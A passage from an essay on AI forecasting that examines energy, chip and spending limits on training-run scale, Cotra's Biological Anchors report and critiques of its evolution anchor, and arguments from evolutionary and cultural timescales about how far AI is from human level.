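Engineers have built neuromorphic chips, which copy some of these features. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and ran on about 70 milliwatts. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. That is about 10,000 times the power per neuron that the brain uses, although Intel's neurons are much simpler than real ones and can run up to 20 times faster.

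In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on NorthPole, a brain-inspired chip that keeps its memory next to its processors. The chip was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest-responding GPU in IBM's comparison. In 2025 Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip and reported that it used half the energy of comparable models on a small GPU.

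Putting memory beside the processors can save a lot of energy, at least when the model is small enough to fit in that memory. The leading LLMs are hundreds of times larger and still run on GPUs or similar chips such as Google's TPUs. No one has yet shown that neuromorphic hardware can train one of them, let alone on the 20 watts a brain uses.

### Is a wasteful machine less intelligent?

The brain runs on 20 watts, and people use this figure to support two claims. One is that AI systems can't be truly intelligent if they need so much energy. The other is that energy will run out before scaling reaches human-level intelligence.

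Energy use is weak evidence about intelligence. Google cut the energy used by the median Gemini prompt 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mainly by improving its models, but that is no reason to think Gemini became 33 times more intelligent. A chess program also plays the same moves on an efficient laptop as on an inefficient one, if both have time to finish the calculation. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. Even Chollet's definition, which treats intelligence as efficiency, is about how efficiently a system learns from experience, not how much electricity it uses.

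High energy use may still be a sign of a poor learning method. The brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible at that power, and today's methods and chips must be very far from the best possible. That is a reason to expect better ones eventually, but it isn't evidence about whether the present ones will reach human level first.

### Epoch's ceiling for 2030

Whether energy will stop scaling depends on power stations, chips and budgets. In 2024, Epoch AI examined four constraints that might prevent the computation used in training runs from growing fourfold a year until 2030.

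| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency matters because each layer of a network can start only after the previous layer has finished, and each batch of training data can be processed only after the batch before it. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more no longer reduces this delay. Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, were likely to be feasible. It expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second.

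Such a run is 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1's. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

Epoch AI thought the leading American company could probably get 8 GW for one training run by 2030. It forecast about 30 GW of capacity for AI in American data centres by then, and assumed the company would have a third of that and use 80% of its share for the run. The 80% looks generous, because Epoch has also estimated that AI power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and answering users. If only a third of the company's share goes to training, that leaves 3.3 GW, which isn't enough.

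### Power, chips and money in 2026

Training is roughly on schedule. Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest run in Epoch's public figures, and the 2030 ceiling is 400 times higher. At fourfold to fivefold growth a year, developers would reach it in 2029. (Companies keep many of their training runs secret, so there may already be a larger one.)

The largest site under construction that Epoch tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.3 GW in 2028, or about 3 GW with cooling. That is half what the 2030 run would need, so a developer would have to link several sites or build a much bigger one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the power requirements of the largest AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. If that continues, the largest one in 2030 will need 9 GW.

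Connecting a data centre to the grid may be harder than paying for its electricity. Epoch estimated that building enough power stations would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030, which a company already buying them could afford. But new transmission lines in the United States take about ten years, and new power plants recently waited five years on average for a connection. PJM, which runs the grid for Virginia and a dozen other states, fell 6.6 GW short of its reliability target in its December 2025 auction. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut power to large new data centres in an emergency. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to avoid the problem by generating their own power off the grid.

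Chips could become the tighter limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training run keeps growing four or five times a year, its share of new computing power would have to rise 7- to 16-fold in four years. Developers have some room for this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for only 20–30% of the world's AI computation in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. They can also run each training job for longer. But the largest run can't keep growing this much faster than chip sales for many years.

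Spending also cannot keep growing at its current rate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch estimates the growth at fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring Anthropic's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year, roughly a twelfth of the American economy.

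### Could the limits come before human level?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report, still expects the growth to continue to 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release could take another 20 to 25 years.

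These forecasts are compatible because developers can probably make the largest training runs a few hundred times larger before 2030, but can't repeat that increase in the following five years without an enormous expansion of the economy or much better chips. Energy won't prevent human-level AI if it requires a run only 400 times as large as today's largest known one. If current methods would require a run a million times as large, developers will have to find better methods or wait a very long time.

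Belova and colleagues argue that scaling is already running into physical limits, including local grid failures and water shortages, and that answering users now takes more energy than training. They propose replacing one giant model with many small specialists, some of which could run on a phone. Their concern about the energy used to answer users is reasonable, but switching to small models isn't the only way to reduce it. Google achieved its 33-fold saving while pursuing the usual large-model strategy, which included using smaller models trained by larger ones.

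A human-level system would also use a lot of energy after training if it did much of the world's work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* assumes about 10 million tokens for the equivalent of an eight-hour working day. If 90% of those tokens are text the system is rereading, 8% are new input and 2% are output, Couch's estimates of the energy per token imply about 1 kilowatt-hour a day. A person's brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in eight hours. A billion of these artificial workers would need about 44 GW around the clock. Bahi cites a Gartner forecast that implies an average of 64.5 GW for all the world's data centres in 2026, so running a billion artificial workers would require a huge amount of construction, even if training the first one had been affordable.

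## The Biological Anchors report and the computation done by evolution

Nobody knows how much computation human-level AI would require, so it is unclear how much the limits on power, chips and money matter. The best-known attempt to estimate the requirement is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), known as the Biological Anchors report. Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the computation in natural processes that have produced intelligence, such as a child growing up, as a guide to what a machine might need. TAI is transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra expected it to raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

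She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, then lowered that amount each year to allow for better algorithms. She also projected how much computation the largest AI project could afford each year. Transformative AI becomes feasible once the affordable amount passes the required amount. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an online essay about the report, lists her assumptions. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP.

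For the requirement itself, Cotra used six anchors and gave each one a probability of being roughly right.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms, in FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 30 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
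| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors assume a model that does about ten times as much arithmetic per second as a brain. Cotra multiplied that speed by the number of training examples the model would need and by the "horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. The horizon is very short for a model that predicts words, but might be years for one that learns to run a company. The genome anchor assumes a long horizon but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

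### How much computation a brain does

All of this depends on an estimate of the brain's speed, which Cotra took from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating that speed.

One way to estimate the brain's computation is to count the signals passing through its synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and twice a second, for a total of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to imitate each signal, it has to perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. There is also a physical limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so the brain can't be doing vastly more than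 that.

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does. A single Nvidia H100 chip reaches about that speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. Carlsmith estimated only the hardware needed, assuming that somebody had already found the right program to run on it.

### The lifetime anchor

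Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or 32 years, for a person to grow from a baby to peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

Cotra didn't expect a machine to learn this efficiently. GPT-3 had already trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Like Frank, she also thought that babies may be born with useful knowledge. She therefore raised the median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP. She then ruled out the lowest values, because companies could already afford training runs of that size and would have built transformative AI if such runs were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

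Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Even if a brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of the range estimated by counting signals, Grok 4's training took five times as much computation as 32 years of thinking. So if AI systems still lack some human abilities, it probably isn't because their training involves less computation than a human upbringing. More likely explanations are a less efficient learning method, the wrong kind of data or the lack of what evolution builds into a baby.

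This doesn't show that scaling has failed, because Grok 4's training compute is still below Cotra's adjusted medians, which allow for inefficient learning. But those medians assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the adjusted median for the lifetime anchor. Since the economy isn't growing at 30% a year, that would count against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra gave it only a 5% chance.

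### The evolution anchor

Evolution produced the newborn's brain through a very long search. The evolution anchor assumes that engineers would have to repeat this search, using methods about as efficient as natural selection.

Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She then estimated how much computation all nervous systems together do per second. About 10²¹ nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at a time, and each performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The 7 billion people alive when she wrote came to slightly less, 7 × 10²⁴, and for most of evolution there were no people. Multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ FLOP per second gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹.

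By this count, Grok 4's training used as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution, which is less than the anchor by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach the anchor in another 24 years, but developers would run out of money and electricity long before then. If AI does require as much computation as evolution, scaling alone won't produce it in any period that today's developers can plan for.

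Engineers may not need to search as blindly as evolution did, so the shortfall doesn't show that AI is fourteen orders of magnitude away from human level. Cotra pointed out that AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution. If capability depended only on matching evolution's computation, AlphaStar would have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish, but it ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players. StarCraft is only one game, but the result suggests that modern training can produce at least some complex skills with far less computation than natural selection. Cotra estimated a chance of about 90% that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough.

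### Rerunning evolution on a computer

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should be able to do it before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines one version of this argument, in which engineers simulate evolution on fast computers.

They based their estimate on the number of neurons in the world's animals rather than the number of worms. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and giving each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to include other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, and a realistic model of its electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. More detailed models need up to 10,000 times as much computation as the realistic model,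 while models that simulate whole groups of neurons could need up to 1,000 times less than the simple ones.

Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computer time would then take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, though the inputs Shulman and Bostrom list give about 10³⁴ at the low end. Over the year, the full range comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, which includes Cotra's 10⁴¹. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of Moore's Law wouldn't close the gap.

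Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's waste, however. Much of natural selection had little to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. In a dangerous environment, an animal may also die before it benefits from being clever. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten, but they had no good way to tell which. A reduction of 25 powers of ten would bring even their highest total down to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than was used to train Grok 4. With no reduction, the simulation would remain impossible for the foreseeable future. The calculation therefore doesn't establish whether evolving AI on a computer is feasible.

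It also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, makes the same objection to Cotra's count. Evolution took place in a physical environment that already existed, but a programmer would have to use computation to simulate a realistic one. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial world that rewarded abstract reasoning might be a better training ground than an exact copy of nature.

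### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Moravec and Chalmers's argument also assumes that evolution produces intelligence fairly reliably. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is poor evidence of how reliable the process is. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced an intelligent species, every such species would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

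Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. According to the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers, and therefore for theories on which intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this supports easy evolution with almost no reference to biology, which some people will find objectionable. According to the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as though we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Our existence is then weak evidence about how rare intelligence is, so we need other evidence.

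Other animals provide some evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Octopuses, crows and elephants became fairly intelligent on separate evolutionary branches, and people could have existed without any of them. Shulman's slides give three ways to interpret this. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily once animals have nervous systems. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a person may be the hard one. Or the flatworm-like ancestor of all these animals may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to improve, in which case the lucky event came earlier.

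Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many specific ways this could be true, so evolution's success should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

If evolution fails to produce intelligent life on most planets, Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only one successful attempt, and a programmer might have to run many. The researcher Ege Erdil estimated that correcting for this could raise the anchor by a factor of up to a million.

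### Other ways to count evolution's computation

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected Erdil's correction and other criticisms during a 2023 mentorship project. They spent about 20 hours trying to better estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment, which Sempere had said was missing from Cotra's estimate. They gave up, partly because nobody knows how simple an environment could be and still produce intelligence. They then turned to another of Erdil's methods, which calculates how many operations the sunlight reaching Earth could power if each used the least energy that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt used the actual efficiency of a human brain or body instead, and their estimates were slightly lower than Cotra's.

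Others have objected that Cotra counted the wrong thing. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a process in the heart or gut matters as much as a calculation in the brain. The essay proposes simulating every relevant atom and arrives at 10⁷⁰ operations, although the factors it lists multiply to only 10⁶⁰. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes an estimate by Mahoney that counts each copying of a unit of DNA as an operation.

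*Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) counts the chemical operations inside living cells. It defines a "bio-op" as a molecular change that does something biologically useful, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. From the energy each bond takes and the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts that photosynthesis captures, it calculates that all life on Earth performs 10³³ to 10³⁵ bio-ops a second, or 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² over 4 billion years. By this count, one human body performs about as many operations a second as all the world's computers combined, and at most a few percent of the body's operations take place in the signalling between neurons.

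| What the estimate counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Solar energy, at the human body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Solar energy, at the brain's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Activity in nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Solar energy, at the physical limit of efficiency (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Cotra's count, corrected for selection effects (Erdil) | up to 10⁴⁷ |
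| Copying of DNA (Mahoney) | 10⁴⁸ |
| The same, plus making RNA and proteins (Mahoney) | about 10⁵⁰ |
| Chemical changes in all living cells (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² |
| Every relevant atom (*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*) | 10⁶⁰ |

These totals differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁹, mostly because they count different things. A bio-op isn't a FLOP, and most of the chemistry in a cell keeps the cell alive. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers can run computers on electricity without reinventing the molecules that supply a cell with energy. Lloyd and Reilly infer from their numbers that it may be too soon to expect AI to be as efficient and sophisticated as natural intelligence. That would follow only if a large share of the operations they count went into evolving intelligence, which they don't show.

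The higher counts weaken the evolution anchor as an upper limit, because Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough to run the nervous systems but might not be enough to repeat the evolution that produced them.

### The forecast and its largest error

Cotra combined the anchors to estimate a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's original 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten. By 2022, she had moved her own median earlier, to 2040. Most forecasts in 2026 fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

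In his retrospective, Alexander traces the error mainly to one input. He relies on John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while the forecasts had assumed an improvement of only about 30%. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the error.

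Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where researchers hadn't already found the easy improvements. Even the 16-month rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been far too low.

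Cotra's most probable anchor, the medium horizon, requires 100 billion times as much computation as GPT-3's training run. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach that level about 11 years after GPT-3, in 2031. At 3.6-fold a year, it would take 20 years. Physical computation grew at that same rate, so 20 years is also roughly how long it would take with bigger budgets and cheaper chips but no better algorithms.

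Crox got a similar result, AGI in 2030, when he put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model. This is weaker support than it seems, because the calculation assumes that growth continues at a pace developers may not be able to afford, and nobody has confirmed that 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is the right target. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured algorithmic progress depends on larger scale, so the rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress aren't independent.

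David Schneider-Joseph pointed out another weakness in the target, in a comment that Alexander repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient 2020 algorithms were than the brain, and she did so partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If so, the requirement isn't tied to 2020 algorithms, and counting algorithmic progress from that year is arbitrary.

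### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that a brain and a computer program use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He compared the approach to a deliberately silly forecast that AGI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses.

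Yudkowsky also pointed to earlier failures, such as Moravec's use of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. He expected someone to invent a new method that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, probably well before the 2050s. As Alexander puts it, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but by 1920 people could, and projecting existing trends wouldn't have predicted the change.

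Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, accepted many of the specific criticisms but thought they missed the report's purpose. His Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the method is useful for ruling out extreme dates. Someone who thinks AI can't possibly arrive this century, for example, has to explain why even as much computation as evolution used wouldn't be enough. This is a good defence of the report against confident sceptics, but it works less well for early dates, because Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

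Alexander argues that Yudkowsky was right about the date but mostly wrong about the reason. Scaling laws have largely held since 2020, and progress came from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra's model describes. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that reasoning models were the kind of new method he had in mind, but Alexander considers them too small a change to count. Reasoning models did bring large gains from a use of computation that Cotra hadn't measured, but developers still improve them by adding computation.

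Alexander also defends the odd anchors by arguing that they hardly affect the result. The lowest and highest roughly cancel out, and removing all but the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. The blogger nostalgebraist had concluded from the same feature that a complicated model may depend on just one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, criticised the report for using single values for very uncertain growth rates. The size of the error in algorithmic progress supports both criticisms.

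Yudkowsky reluctantly offered his own anchor. According to Alexander's review, reposted as *Bio Anchors*, he thought Moravec failed by ignoring the computation needed for training, and that the right amount lies somewhere between that of a human childhood and that of evolution. On Cotra's numbers, that range runs from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The largest known training run used less than 10²⁷ FLOP, near the low end.

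## Biological and cultural evolution took far longer: what follows

The evolution anchor measures nature's head start in computation. A simpler argument for thinking that AI is far from human level measures it in years:

1. Nervous systems evolved for about 600 million years before any animal had a human brain. People then took many thousands of years to build up the knowledge that a modern adult relies on.
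2. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years.
3. If nature took a very long time to produce something, it is hard to produce, and engineers will need a long time too.
4. AI is therefore probably still far from human level.

The dates in the first two premises are roughly right. The last column of the table scales the 600 million years down to one calendar year ending now.

| Event | Years ago | Time before the end of the year |
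|---|---|---|
| First neurons | 600 million | 1 year |
| First mammals | 225 million | 4½ months |
| Human and chimpanzee lines split | 6 to 7 million | 4 days |
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 2 days |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 4 hours |
| Farming | 12,000 | 10 minutes |
| Writing | 5,000 | 4 minutes |
| Printing press in Europe | 580 | 30 seconds |
| Dartmouth workshop on "artificial intelligence" (1956) | 70 | 4 seconds |
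| ChatGPT (2022) | 4 | 0.2 seconds |

### Does a long wait mean a hard problem?

The third premise is the weak one. Evolution took some 200 million years to get from the first neurons to the first flying insects, while engineers took 50 years to get from George Cayley's manned glider of 1853 to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Things that evolved early can also be hard to engineer. Living cells appeared within about a billion years of the Earth's formation, yet chemists still can't build one from simple chemicals.

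How long evolution takes depends partly on what natural selection favours. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated in 1994 that a patch of light-sensitive skin could become an eye like a fish's in fewer than 400,000 generations if selection steadily favoured sharper sight. Selection has never favoured intelligence that steadily. A bigger brain uses a lot of energy, and most animals leave more offspring by being stronger, faster or better at resisting disease.

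The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so fairly simple changes might have made them much better at both. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately select for useful abilities. Richard Ngo replied in 2020 that a talent for learning from others may be of little use until an animal already has a good memory and good social skills. If so, evolution took so long partly because these other abilities had to come first.

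Evolution also works slowly. Natural selection changes a species' genes once a generation, and only about 260,000 generations, at 25 years each, separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Meta's training program adjusted the parameters of Llama 3.1 roughly a million times in 72 days. The comparison is loose, because each generation tests a whole population and each training step uses a few million tokens. But the two processes make changes at such different rates that years are a poor unit for comparing them.

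### The genomic bottleneck

Genes also pass on little information compared with what it would take to specify the brain's wiring. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of DNA. Each letter is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

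The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of neuron should connect, and leave the details to development and learning. Everything evolution passes on to a baby fits in 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with intelligence. GPT-3's parameters take about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 460 times as much.

A short recipe can still be very hard for engineers to discover, just as a 20-character password is nearly impossible to guess even though it takes up almost no space.

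Zador stresses how valuable the recipe is. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt, so most of what animals do can't come from learning alone. He thinks AI researchers should study how brains are wired as well as how they learn. In 2024 he and his colleagues put some artificial networks through a similar bottleneck, compressing their connections by several orders of magnitude. Before any further training, the restored networks performed some tasks nearly as well as the originals. These were small networks for tasks such as recognising images, so the result doesn't show how much of human intelligence a short recipe could provide. If the recipe matters a great deal, it would help explain why children need so much less language than LLMs.

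### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec and the roboticist Rodney Brooks also used evolution's timetable but drew a different lesson. In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could do well at draughts and intelligence tests, yet couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals have been improving their perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, or the last hour and a half on the calendar above. We find seeing and walking easier than algebra because evolution has had far longer to make us good at them.

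Brooks argued in his 1990 essay "Elephants Don't Play Chess" that researchers should start with robots that sense and act. He expected language and reasoning to be fairly simple to add once a machine could cope with the physical world.

Moravec and Brooks accept the third premise, that whatever took a long time to evolve is hard to build, and apply it to each ability separately. The result is much less discouraging for AI developers, because the premise then implies that the reasoning most definitions of AGI emphasise should be among the easier parts of intelligence.

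AI in 2026 partly fits this prediction. GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and AI systems have produced new mathematical results. Physical skills have come more slowly. Waymo's cars drive themselves only in areas the company has prepared, and Anthropic's evidence that Fable 5.2 can control a robot comes from a simulation. But computers now match people at some very old abilities, recognising faces and transcribing clear speech about as well as we do. Brooks was also wrong about the order, since LLMs learned to use language without first learning to move.

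The supply of training data explains the pattern at least as well as evolutionary age does. Developers have trillions of words of text to train on and can check answers in mathematics automatically, but nobody has recorded touch data from trillions of hand movements. If this explanation is right, robots could improve quickly even at skills that evolved long ago, provided companies found a cheap way to collect such data.

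### How culture accumulates

The argument from time also includes the thousands of years in which people accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees and crows invent tools, and chimpanzees learn some tricks from one another, but their tools have stayed simple. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, a wheel that turns forward and doesn't slip back. One person improves a tool, others copy the improvement, and someone later improves it again.

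The ratchet depends on accurate copying. If each generation has a 90% chance of learning a skill correctly, the skill will last about ten generations on average. At 95%, it will last about twenty. In 2012, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland used simulations to argue that such a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase how much culture accumulates.

Copying the right people matters as well. Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, simulated this with learners that were each a single artificial neuron with two inputs. Each learner could settle on either of two patterns in its data, one easy to find and the other harder to find but more useful. When 100 of them learned alone, about 70 found the easy pattern and 30 the useful one. When they also copied one another at random, they all ended up with the easy one. But when learners copied more strongly from those closer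 to the useful pattern, a single neuron that had found it could spread it to the other 99. Cox and Adams chose in advance which pattern was useful, so the model shows how a good idea can spread, but not how people recognise one.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses stranded explorers to show how much each of us depends on this inheritance. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. Like the Yandruwandha, the explorers ate a fern called nardoo, but they skipped some of the steps that make it safe, and both men grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills had human brains and strong reasons to work out how to live there, but they hadn't inherited the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had.

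Henrich's other well-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and when Europeans arrived, they had a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders. Henrich argues that a few thousand people were too few to preserve difficult skills, because people usually copy skills imperfectly and a small population has fewer experts to make up for the loss. Other researchers dispute this, partly because the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to give up some of these practices, so the explorers are better evidence that one person's intelligence isn't enough.

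An experiment published in 2007 supports Henrich's emphasis on learning from others. Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

"Human-level" can therefore mean the level of a person who grew up with modern culture or of a human brain without it. Most definitions of AGI compare AI with educated adults, whose abilities depend on thousands of years of other people's work. An AI system that had to match them without learning from people would face a much harder task than any individual human does.

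### Pope's calculation

Culture changes much faster than genes because people don't have to wait for a new generation to pass on an idea, as Gabora (2013) points out in *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation*. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has made a rough estimate of the difference:

1. A brain adjusts itself at least twice a second, and a generation lasts about 20 years.
2. Each person's brain therefore makes about 1.2 billion adjustments per generation, while natural selection makes one.
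3. Suppose that only one ten-thousandth of what people learn passes into culture. That is still equivalent to about 120,000 adjustments per generation.
4. Culture therefore advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The inputs are guesses, and a change in one brain is a different kind of change from one in a species' genes. But the conclusion holds even if the inputs are far off. If people passed on only one ten-millionth of what they learn, culture would still evolve about 120 times faster than genes.

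Pope uses the estimate to explain why human abilities rose so suddenly. Almost everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, so hundreds of millions of years of learning barely accumulated. Culture let humans pass on what they learned. AI developers never faced this loss to the same degree, because they can save a trained model, copy it in minutes and publish the methods that worked. This is a strong reason not to expect AI to take as long as evolution did.

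The comparison is less favourable to AI once training ends. An LLM loses whatever it learned in a conversation unless its software saves notes, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies if it can't teach its young.

### Do language models get to skip the wait?

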